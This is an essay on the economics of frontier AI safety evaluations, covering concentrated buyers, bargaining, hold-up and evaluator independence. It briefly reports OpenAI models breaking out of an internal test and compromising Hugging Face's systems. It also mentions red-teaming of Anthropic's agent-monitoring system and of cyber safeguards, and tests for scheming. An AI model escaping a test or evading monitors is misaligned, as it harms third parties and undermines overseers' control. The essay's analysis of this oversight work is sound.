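# Who Buys AI Safety Evaluations: Frontier Developers and Governments as Concentrated Buyers

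## What a safety evaluation is, who buys it and who pays

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, test them for dangerous abilities before release and let a small number of outside organisations do some of the testing. These organisations check, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer then usually reports the results in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. The market for this work is small and unusual, because there are very few customers and the customer is often the developer whose model is being tested.

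### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

A safety evaluation tests what harm a model could do or enable, or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods used by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that began building its testing team in November 2023. In the least demanding tests, testers put a set of questions to the model, and a second language model grades the answers against rubrics written by subject experts. In more demanding tests, the model acts as an agent with software tools and passes if it finds a "flag" somewhere inside a target computer system. In the slowest method, testers recruit people and compare how well they do a task with the model's help and with, say, ordinary internet search. AISI estimated that an automated round would take one to two weeks, including reporting, and that a round drawing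 heavily on human experts would take several weeks. It also considered the science too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe based on such tests.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors the agents at work inside the company. The attempt turned up several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. (Usage varies. AISI also counts an expert's open-ended probing of a model's abilities as red-teaming, while OpenAI keeps the word for attacks on safeguards.)

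Sometimes the outsider runs no tests and instead reviews the developer's safety report or the methods behind it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI worried that somebody might retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, so its staff did this themselves to see how dangerous the result would be. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. Over several weeks, outside assessors examined the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Such a review lets outsiders assess work they could not repeat, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that reading a method will not reveal mistakes in how somebody carried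 it out.

An audit covers the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and makes decisions about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an outsider with deep access to confidential information checking whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and measuring its systems and practices against a standard. The nearest concrete case is an Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

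The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes for which a developer might use an outside evaluator. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own tests. In robustness, the outsider investigates the same question using its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a virologist or extra help before a launch. Only confirmation and robustness give the public an independent view of the model, but developers can report all three as external testing in a system card.

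### The parties and the money

Frontier developers are the main customers for safety evaluations and also do the most testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, found that developers had run 68% of them internally. Outside evaluators therefore sell to clients who can often do the work themselves or skip it.

State safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. Britain has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Most other governments have nothing comparable. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the first wave of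 institutes put standing evaluation capacity in a few high-income countries.

External evaluators include nonprofits, such as METR, and companies, such as EquiStamp, which builds and runs tests. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model hiding its aims from the people who supervise it. On a larger scale, Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. The Frontier Model Forum still counts few organisations able to do the work rigorously and securely. Philanthropic funders support the nonprofits. METR lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts among its supporters.

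Safety evaluations are funded in three main ways. In the first, the developer chooses an evaluator and pays for the work. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline it. It says that payment never depends on the result. In the second, a government pays for its own staff, as at AISI and CAISI, or for outside help. For example, the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, has a technical assistance contract with METR that provides a small part of METR's income. In the third, a philanthropist pays for salaries and overheads, and the developer provides only access to its models, internal information and staff time. METR mostly works this way, and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers.

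These arrangements overlap in practice. AISI appears on METR's list of donors, so some of METR's "philanthropic" money is public money. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' gifts, granted $200,000 to Apart Research for manipulation tests on behalf of the EU AI Office, so a philanthropist pays for an evaluation that a government body receives. Free model use is even harder to classify. METR acknowledges that it relies on "significant free tokens" from developers (tokens are the units in which companies meter use of a model) but does not count them as funding, whereas OpenAI lists credits of the same kind as a form of compensation. Whether these tokens count as payment affects how independent METR looks.

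### The buyer that pays nothing

Before release, a model runs only where its developer chooses to run it, so an outside tester needs the developer to provide a connection and an allowance of queries. Serious work often needs more, such as a version with the safeguards off or a view of the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions without safeguards, and let several other organisations read the reasoning. Because the developer controls this access, it decides whether the test takes place, and largely on what terms. In that sense the developer is the buyer that matters, even when it pays the evaluator nothing and a foundation funds the salaries.

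Governments are in much the same position. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit its models for a review that OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted. Developers decide on each outside tester separately, and Meta has accepted at least one. METR's *Why donate?* lists Meta among the four developers that took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control.

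In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, said that because companies hand over private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Other testers described having days with a model where they once had weeks, and sharing a single connection whose usage cap they hit quickly. Chan attributes these limits to the voluntary arrangement. They may also arise because developers are racing to release and testing has become expensive for everyone, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. But a tester with a legal right to three weeks would get three weeks whatever the release schedule, so the limits are clearly due at least partly to access being voluntary.

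A developer has less control over testing once a model is public. Anyone can then buy ordinary access, and testers of an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes) need not deal with the developer at all. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments still rest on public information and public products. Such tests can't cover models that haven't launched or that a developer uses only internally, and by 2026 several of the most worrying incidents involved such models.

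### From GPT-4 to late 2026

OpenAI says GPT-4, launched in 2023, was the first model it let independent groups examine in early versions before release. AISI started work in November 2023 and within about a year had published results for four large language models and run several pre-release tests. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk.

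The governments then changed their emphasis. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The US Commerce Secretary renamed the American one that June, which Carvao (2025) described as a move from safety towards "secure innovation". Testing continued. In May 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Critics of the voluntary system should therefore acknowledge that it does produce access, and that this access is sometimes deep.

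Political pressure for independent scrutiny rose sharply after an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By the end of September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside assessors employee-like access, and the White House had reached a voluntary safety accord with leading companies.

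The US government's own testing body did not grow to match. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it had not published the text. ABC News reported that by November the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A state institute need not please developers to keep its budget, but it may have to please the government.

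### Three meanings of concentration

People who call this market concentrated may be referring to any of three facts. First, few organisations pay for evaluations. Economists call a market with few buyers an oligopsony (or a monopsony if there is only one), and a good deal of bargaining theory applies to it. Second, few organisations control access to models. State institutes are not among them, because they also have to ask for access. Any particular unreleased model has only one gatekeeper, however many developers there are. Third, the philanthropic money that lets a group like METR refuse developers' money comes from a small group of donors.

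Control over model access, demand for evaluations and the number of payers can change independently. Even if a dozen new foundations started funding evaluators, a test of an unreleased OpenAI model would still need OpenAI's permission. The Illinois law will create demand for audits without adding payers, because the developer hires the auditor. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the one attempt at measurement, groups philanthropic, corporate and government sources together. It found that the money for outside evaluations comes from a small, recurring set of these sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce, but it could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

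Chris Canal, chief executive of the small firm EquiStamp, told Axios that the company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could search for vulnerabilities on the open internet.

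Whether any client would cover that cost is a question about prices, and whether a few large buyers push down what evaluators earn or scarce skills push it up. It is also a question about scope, meaning which risks, models and questions an evaluation covers and who chooses them, because the harder test may never exist if nobody pays for it. Independence matters when an evaluator has bad news to publish about a company whose permission it will need again for the next model. The last question is whether evaluators can stay in business, since a firm that has already hired the specialists and bought the exploits can lose much of its income when a single client takes the work in-house.

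## What economic theory predicts when buyers are few

A mining town with a single employer is the classroom example of monopsony. The mine can attract more workers only by raising the wage, and it must then pay everyone the higher wage, including people who would have worked for less. An extra worker therefore costs the mine more than that worker's own wage. So the mine hires fewer people than it would if it had to compete for them, and it pays them less than their work is worth to it.

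*Monopsony power in the labor market* measures the gap between the value of a worker's output and the wage as a fraction of the wage, called the markdown. In the textbook model, the markdown equals 1 divided by the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Let p be the price of a day's testing, V the value of one more day to the buyer, and ε the elasticity. One more day costs the buyer p, plus an extra p/ε in total because the price rises on all the days it was already buying. The buyer stops adding days when V = p + p/ε, so (V − p)/p = 1/ε. An elasticity of 4 gives a markdown of 25% and a price equal to 80% of the value, while an elasticity of 1 gives a price equal to half the value.

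Rival buyers weaken the effect quickly. In the simplest model with several buyers, each one's markdown is its share of purchases divided by the elasticity of supply, so four equal buyers facing an elasticity of 4 would pay about 94% of the work's value. Outside jobs also weaken the effect, because a security researcher who dislikes what evaluation pays can work at a bank or a developer instead. But buyers can have this power for other reasons, including workers' preferences for certain kinds of jobs. Someone who wants to work on catastrophic risk, but outside the companies that build the models, may accept low pay even if there are many possible buyers.

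The textbook model fits safety evaluations badly because it assumes one price for all sellers. Developers negotiate with each evaluator separately, under what Brundage and colleagues describe as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can pay one firm more without paying the others more, so it lacks the mine's reason for buying too little. The model also assumes many small sellers who accept the buyer's price, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. With so few buyers and capable sellers, supply and demand determine only a range of possible prices, and the price within that range depends on what each side could do without the other.

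### Bargaining over one test

Suppose a test costs a small firm £300,000 to run and is worth £600,000 to a developer, perhaps because it would reveal a flaw before customers found it. Any price between those figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. If they split the £300,000 gain evenly, the price is £450,000.

Now suppose that the developer's own staff could do an equally useful test for £400,000. The developer won't pay an outsider more than that, so the range shrinks to between £300,000 and £400,000, and an even split gives £350,000. The firm's work is as good as before, but it earns £100,000 less because its client has an alternative, which bargaining theorists call an outside option. (The even split is an assumption. In some bargaining models an outside option merely caps the price, which here would be £400,000. Either way the price falls.)

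The firm may have alternatives too. If a second developer offers £350,000 for the same team's time, the firm will accept no less from the first, and the even split rises to £375,000. Scarce skills can therefore push prices up even with only two possible buyers. Having few buyers makes evaluations cheap if those buyers can manage without outsiders or don't compete for the same people.

A nonprofit that values the findings at more than the work costs would accept a price of zero without any pressure from the buyer. The two sides would bargain instead over how many days of access the nonprofit gets and what it may publish. METR, which takes no money from developers, is in roughly this position, so the zero price of its work is weak evidence of developers' bargaining power. METR may still reduce what commercial firms can charge, because the most a developer will pay a firm falls if it can get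 some of the same work from a nonprofit for free.

### The hold-up problem

So far the firm could save its full £300,000 by walking away, but real firms usually can't. Suppose £200,000 of the cost is salaries that the firm must pay its specialists whether or not the deal goes ahead. Refusing the job now saves only £100,000, so the firm would accept as little as that. The developer's limit is still £400,000. Splitting the difference evenly gives a price of £250,000, which is £50,000 less than the test costs. The firm accepts anyway, because it would lose £200,000 by refusing.

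Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side makes an investment that is useful mainly for dealing with the other, and the other then bargains as though the investment had cost nothing. A firm that expects this won't hire the specialists, because they would cost £200,000 and the contract would bring in only £150,000 above the remaining costs. The developer then runs the test itself for £400,000, although an outsider could have done it for £300,000, and nobody outside the company examines the model. Both sides end up worse off than they could have been, though neither acted in bad faith.

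The obvious remedy is to agree the price before the firm hires anyone, when the even split is still £350,000. But such a contract has to describe the work months ahead, which is hard because developers change their models and move their release dates. A retainer that covers salaries between jobs would be more robust to such changes, as would staff and tools that the firm can use for several clients. A foundation that pays the salaries also solves the problem, because it takes on the sunk cost.

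EquiStamp's harder cybersecurity test has the same structure. If the firm bought the software flaws before any client had committed to the test, it would already have spent the money when negotiations began. The client could then offer a price that covered only the remaining work.

Evaluators can sometimes hold up developers, because an outside team that already knows a developer's systems is hard to replace a week before launch. The threat is weak while outside testing is voluntary, because the developer can release without it. If the law required an outside evaluator, the developer could no longer use its own staff, and the most it would pay would go back up to £600,000. Even with the salaries already sunk, the price would then be £350,000, enough to cover the firm's costs. But if a second approved auditor offered to do the job for £320,000, the price would drop to £210,000. An audit law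 may therefore raise evaluators' incomes most while few of them qualify.

### What an evaluator stands to lose

At £250,000 the firm loses money on the contract, but it would be £150,000 worse off without it, because it could avoid only £100,000 of its costs. Economists call that £150,000 a quasi-rent, which the firm would lose if the developer left. The sunk salaries that weakened the firm's bargaining position on price also give it a strong reason to keep the developer happy.

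*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises a theory of auditor independence that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. An audit costs less when the auditor already knows the client's books. Firms therefore bid below cost to win a new client and recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs. This later surplus is called a quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client switches to another firm, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor that hides something for one client may lose all the others if the truth comes out. DeAngelo treated the quasi-rents from an auditor's whole clientele as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent.

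In a simple model, an evaluator with fewer clients has less to lose by concealing a bad finding. The evaluator has n clients, each worth the same quasi-rent q, and is certain to lose one of them if it reports a bad finding about that client. Concealing the finding keeps q, but with probability x the concealment is exposed and the other n − 1 clients leave, for an expected loss of x(n − 1)q. Concealment is therefore profitable when x is below 1/(n − 1), which is 50% with three clients and about 3% with thirty.

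An auditor of listed companies can keep adding clients for decades, but an evaluator of frontier models soon runs out of developers. With six equally valuable clients, silence is still profitable if the chance of exposure is below 20%. Dependence on one large client raises this threshold. If that client provides a share s of the firm's quasi-rents, the threshold becomes s/(1 − s), so once s passes a half, silence is profitable even if exposure is certain.

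These figures rest on strong assumptions. If the evaluator would lose the client only half the time after an honest report, the threshold for three equal clients falls from 50% to 25%. The calculation also leaves out conscience, professional pride and legal liability, all of which favour honesty. But it assumes that the other clients would leave if they learned of the concealment, which is doubtful when they are also developers, since they might welcome an evaluator that keeps bad news quiet. The risk of losing other customers deters concealment more when those customers rely on the reports, as governments or insurers might.

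Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors face a significant learning curve, and that DeAngelo had said little about why clients would want a good audit. They also thought DeAngelo's second 1981 paper was vague about how a large bond improves audit quality. The paper defined quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it, but a large bond mainly gives the auditor a reason to report. In AI evaluation, discovery depends heavily on the client. A developer that gives testers only three days and a capped connection makes discovery less likely without asking anyone to conceal anything.

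Auditors also have a reason to be stricter with important clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) points out that a large client can do its auditor the most damage if the audit turns out to be negligent. According to the paper, a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five biggest accounting firms. The paper found those firms no more lenient towards clients that were important to a local office. An AI evaluator would feel the same pressure only if missing a danger could cost it a lot of money through lawsuits or lost business.

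Low prices make the bond smaller. McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, model an auditor that turns down a bribe if accepting it would put too much future profit at risk. The smallest bribe worth taking is x × f × δ/(1 − δ), where x is the chance of getting caught, f is the yearly fee (the model sets costs to zero, so this is all profit) and δ is the value today of £1 next year. If δ is 0.9 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the bribe has to be at least 1.8 years' profit. If tough bargaining halves the profit, it halves the necessary bribe as well. (The bribe need not be cash in an envelope. It could be a purchase of consulting services.)

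McLennan and Park conclude that honest auditors need to earn a premium, and honesty can collapse if too many reputable competitors enter and erode that premium. DeAngelo's theory does not require a barrier to entry. Applied to AI evaluations, McLennan and Park's model implies that a developer that bargains its evaluator's fee down to cost also makes the evaluator's reports less believable, whether or not it wants to.

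### Shopping for a favourable result

More evaluators would reduce dependence on the few that exist, but research on credit ratings gives reasons to doubt that competition would make evaluators better. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, much as developers choose their evaluators.

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2012, a rating agency announces its fee, studies the bond and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating. In their model, two truthful agencies produce a worse outcome overall than one truthful agency does. (Two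 truthful agencies still beat one that inflates.)

Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that issuers could exploit trusting investors by shopping for ratings even if every agency reported honestly, and that noisier ratings made this easier. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of several honest evaluators has an independent 10% chance of missing it. A developer that commissions one evaluation has a 10% chance of a clean report. If it commissions two and publishes the better one, the chance rises to 19%, and with five it is 41%. If the developer had to publish both of two reports, the chance that both were clean would be 1%.

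For this to work, the client must be able to withhold a result, and some readers must take the published one at face value. Developers write their own system cards, so they can often leave results out, and readers would struggle to notice. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation scores as stand-ins for abilities that users can't assess themselves. Bolton and colleagues suggest that fund managers may trust ratings because their pay barely depends on how the bonds perform. A busy official may have as little reason to question a system card. A sceptical reader would treat a missing report as bad news only if they knew that someone had commissioned it.

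In the model of Bolton and colleagues, paying a rating agency in advance, whatever rating it gives, removes its reason to inflate ratings. Buyers can still shop for a favorable rating unless every commissioned rating must be published. An agency paid before it starts work may also become lazy, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to oversee its methods.

OpenAI's policy that payment never depends on the result resembles the first of these remedies. It removes the incentive to favor the developer within a single contract, but an evaluator may still do so in the hope of winning the next one. Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for repeat customers and large customers, and frontier developers are both.

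In Wang and Xu's (2015) model of credit ratings, more competition among agencies makes ratings less accurate when issuers pay for them. Competition makes ratings more accurate if agencies may publish ratings that nobody ordered. If a third party pays, all the agencies report truthfully. Outsiders can run tests that nobody ordered only once an AI model is on sale, so if the comparison with credit ratings holds, having more evaluators should help more after release than before it.

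### Do developers want strict evaluators?

One objection is that a lenient evaluation is worthless to the developer because nobody would believe it, so a developer that wants trust has to hire a strict evaluator.

Simunic and Stein explain that lenders and shareholders, knowing that managers may hide problems, charge more or refuse to deal when the accounts lack a credible audit. Managers then have a selfish reason to want strict auditors. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an even chance that a model has a serious flaw. A clean report cuts that chance to about 1% if the evaluator catches 99% of such flaws, but only to about 9% if it catches 90%. A hospital about to rely on the model should therefore care a great deal about which evaluator the developer hired.

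But the mechanism depends on people who can withhold something from the developer, as the hospital can by refusing to buy. People who might die in an epidemic that a terrorist started with the model's help have no such leverage. Market demand for strict testing should therefore be strongest for faults that hurt customers, such as unreliability or data leaks, and weakest for catastrophes that mostly hurt other people. Governments and insurers can partly fill this gap by requiring a credible evaluation before they buy the model or insure its risks.

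Developers also differ in how much they have to hide. In McLennan and Park's model, companies that are privately confident of their condition pay extra for reputable auditors, while those with doubts choose auditors who take bribes. This benefits the confident companies' customers, but it also means that the developers most in need of a strict evaluation are the least likely to order one. An audit law would force such developers to buy audits, but some would want only the certificate.

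Strictness is hard to see from outside. Users of company accounts can't watch the audit, so they judge it by the auditor's name, as Simunic and Stein point out. The big accounting firms had decades to build a reputation. Many AI evaluators are only a few years old, and if one misses a danger, it may be a long time before anyone finds out.

A developer may even want both kinds of evaluation, because its engineers benefit from knowing the worst before launch and its sales staff benefit from a reassuring system card. It can test harshly in private and report gently in public, so evidence that developers value harsh private testing doesn't show that they want harsh public reports. I expect the reply to hold for well-known evaluators and for risks that paying customers bear, but to be weak for the catastrophic risks that much frontier testing is about.

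### Results that everyone can use

Even a developer that wants strict tests will pay only for the benefit it receives. A published evaluation also helps insurers, governments and rival developers, and the developer can't charge them for that benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and people who don't pay are hard to exclude. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

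Esposito and Zhang (2026) apply this to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A producer who captures only a fraction α of a benchmark's value to society invests until α times the extra social value equals the extra cost. If α is 0.2, the producer stops once another £1 of spending would bring society less than £5 of benefit, which leaves undone any work that would bring society between £1 and £5 for each £1 spent.

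Suppose that, in the invented bargain, a harder version of the test costs another £200,000 and would be worth £1 million to society, of which the developer would receive £100,000. The developer will decline it, because the extra cost exceeds the developer's benefit and no price would leave both sides better off. The scope of testing may therefore be too narrow even if the price of the ordinary test is fair.

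Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to grow. A question can distinguish between the best models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do. As models improve, fewer experts can write such questions, and each further increase in difficulty costs more. A developer that was willing to pay for tests one year may therefore be unwilling to pay for the harder ones needed the next.

Concentration among buyers could encourage spending on tests that benefit the whole industry. A developer with half the market gains more from public confidence in AI than one with a twentieth of it, so it has more reason to pay for such tests. A government can buy them on behalf of everyone if it has the budget and can get access to the model.

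### Four predictions

Dave and colleagues note that questions about evaluators' independence and market structure are hard to study because the answers depend on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can't observe the same evaluator testing the same model in a market with fifty buyers. Their next best option is to compare existing contracts, tests and firms, and the theory yields a prediction for each of the four questions about this market.

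Under the bargaining model, an evaluator should charge less for similar work when the client could do it in-house. A developer with a large testing team should therefore pay less per specialist day than a government department without one. If both pay about the same, and prices follow the salaries of scarce experts, then developers' outside options matter less than the model implies. A fair comparison would need to account for bulk discounts and free access to models.

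The public-good argument predicts that expensive tests whose benefits go mostly to strangers will be more common when a government or philanthropist pays than when a developer does. Developers should spend their own money mainly on tests that protect their customers, their launches or their reputations. The prediction would fail if developers regularly paid outsiders for expensive tests of catastrophic risks when no law or customer required them to.

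Independence is harder to measure, because a mild report may just mean that the model is safe. The best evidence would come from comparing two evaluators that test the same version of a model with similar access, when only one depends on the developer for much of its income. The dependent evaluator should report fewer or milder problems, especially before release, when few others can check its work.

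The evaluators least likely to survive should be those that hired staff or built tools for one developer without a retainer or a long contract. When that developer brings the work in-house, these evaluators should close, shrink or sell themselves more often than firms of similar size whose staff can switch to other clients' work.

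## What system cards show about who tests and what gets tested

System cards are the fullest public record of who tests frontier models, because the contracts behind the tests are mostly confidential. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, matched each of the 519 evaluations in a sample of 75 cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations, and outsiders ran only about 166, or roughly two per card.

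The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards. Working with several developers makes them less dependent on any one, but a weakness in one evaluator's methods can distort what the public knows about several companies' models. Some of these evaluators also receive funding from developers whose models they help test.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and state institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff, so it was probably larger than the two combined.

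These organisations are also geographically concentrated. In December 2025 eight evaluators, all in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. They included METR, the research institute RAND and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

State institutes elsewhere take part in tests, but others often set the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. An organisation's name on a report is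 therefore weak evidence that it chose the questions.

### What the counts leave out

Evaluations are hard to count, partly because one assessment can include several tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stronger and weaker safeguards, came out on 1 September. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, but METR also assessed whether the model could automate AI research. METR had ten business days of access, could see the model's reasoning, and ran three tests of its own. One required the model to do open-ended research and write a report, another was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and the third tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

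However, METR relied mainly on other evidence that Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any public model but still lacked expert judgement, and was unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks. This could be counted as one evaluation or three, but neither number would show how much of the assessment relied on information from the developer.

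The same card reports that two contracted firms attacked the safeguards against cyber misuse. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It never got a working attack from the model alone, but in four sessions it got one with help from a weaker model. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Prompt counts are a poor measure of the firms' relative effort, because a script can send thousands in an afternoon.

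The 68% is therefore a share of tests, not of work. Outsiders' share of the work could be lower than their share of tests, because Brundage and colleagues found that they worked with a fraction of developers' computing power, staff and tools, usually for a few weeks at most. It could be higher if outsiders do the slow expert probing while developers run hundreds of automated tests.

Cards also omit a good deal. The 519 may leave out some of the most worrying results, if developers chose not to publish them. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, so readers can't trace their funders. Cards rarely give prices. The most important omission for the question of scope is refused requests. If a developer turned down ten evaluators who asked to test a model for some risk, the model's system card would look the same as if nobody had asked.

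### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers each account for a quarter of spending on evaluations, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, it is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal buyers that would produce the same figure, which is four in the first market and about 1.9 in the second. The second market also has four buyers, but it is about as concentrated as a market with two equal ones. (Competition authorities usually work in percentages, which turns 0.25 into 2,500.)

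Nobody can yet compute this index for spending on safety evaluations, because it requires every significant buyer's total and developers don't publish theirs. Even if they opened their accounts, someone would have to put a price on free model use and decide whether in-house testers' salaries count as spending. METR charges developers nothing, so Anthropic's share of METR's work would be zero in an index based on money, even though Anthropic decides whether that work takes place.

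Counting tests instead of money spent can make the wrong buyer look dominant. Suppose one developer buys ten automated tests at £5,000 each, and another buys a single trial with human volunteers for £450,000. The first developer has 91% of the market by number of tests, which gives an index of 0.83, while the second has 90% by spending, which gives an index of 0.82. The index is almost the same in both cases, even though the dominant buyer is different.

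*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found concentration among the funders of outside evaluations, and compared it with chance because even random funding is uneven. If 20 equal grants were assigned at random to ten funders, some funders would pay for several and others for none, and the concentration index would average about 0.145, compared with 0.10 for an even split. The actual concentration is higher than chance would explain.

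That is a fairly low bar, though, because funders don't choose evaluators at random. Foundations that care about the same risks tend to back the few groups able to test for them, so the same names would probably recur even in a healthy field. Public donor lists also rarely give amounts. METR's public list, for example, doesn't show which donors METR depends on most. So the finding is good evidence that funders overlap, but weaker evidence that any one of them has power over what evaluators do.

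### Social impacts and dangerous abilities

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey that covers different topics. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It looked for evaluations of seven social impacts and scored the detail of each report from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough for a reader to understand and interpret the result). The table gives its counts for developers and outsiders. Each outside entry is one source's evaluation of one model, so a paper that tests ten models counts ten times.

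| Social impact | Developers' release reports covering it | Outside entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The gap overstates the difference in thoroughness, because a developer scores 0 for every topic it leaves out, while an outside study is counted only on topics it covers. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports were zeros. The rest averaged about 1.7, so developers report in less detail than outsiders, but much of the gap comes from topics they skip. Reuel and colleagues scored only how fully a test was reported, so a bad test could still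 score well.

The outsiders in this survey are mostly academics and people who run public leaderboards, who need only ordinary access to a released model. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those organisations mainly test for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Organisations with access to models before release have a different list of concerns. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who receive non-public information focus mostly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. METR also tests for autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to do long and complex jobs, including AI research, without human help.

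Anthropic's recent cards fit this description. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that METR had tested Claude Mythos 5 for its ability to automate AI research, which METR also examined for the September model. In July Anthropic reported that AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. OpenAI similarly chose cybersecurity and biosafety testers for GPT-5, but other developers may behave differently. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more in their involvement with outside testers.

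For the September model, Anthropic used its own standard tests for bias, child safety, self-harm and elections. It also used its own test for harmful manipulation, in which a version of the model without safeguards runs an influence campaign. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with the more serious of its risk tiers, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy for the model and used simulated targets instead of people. An independent trial with human subjects would be the natural next step, but it would be slow and expensive.

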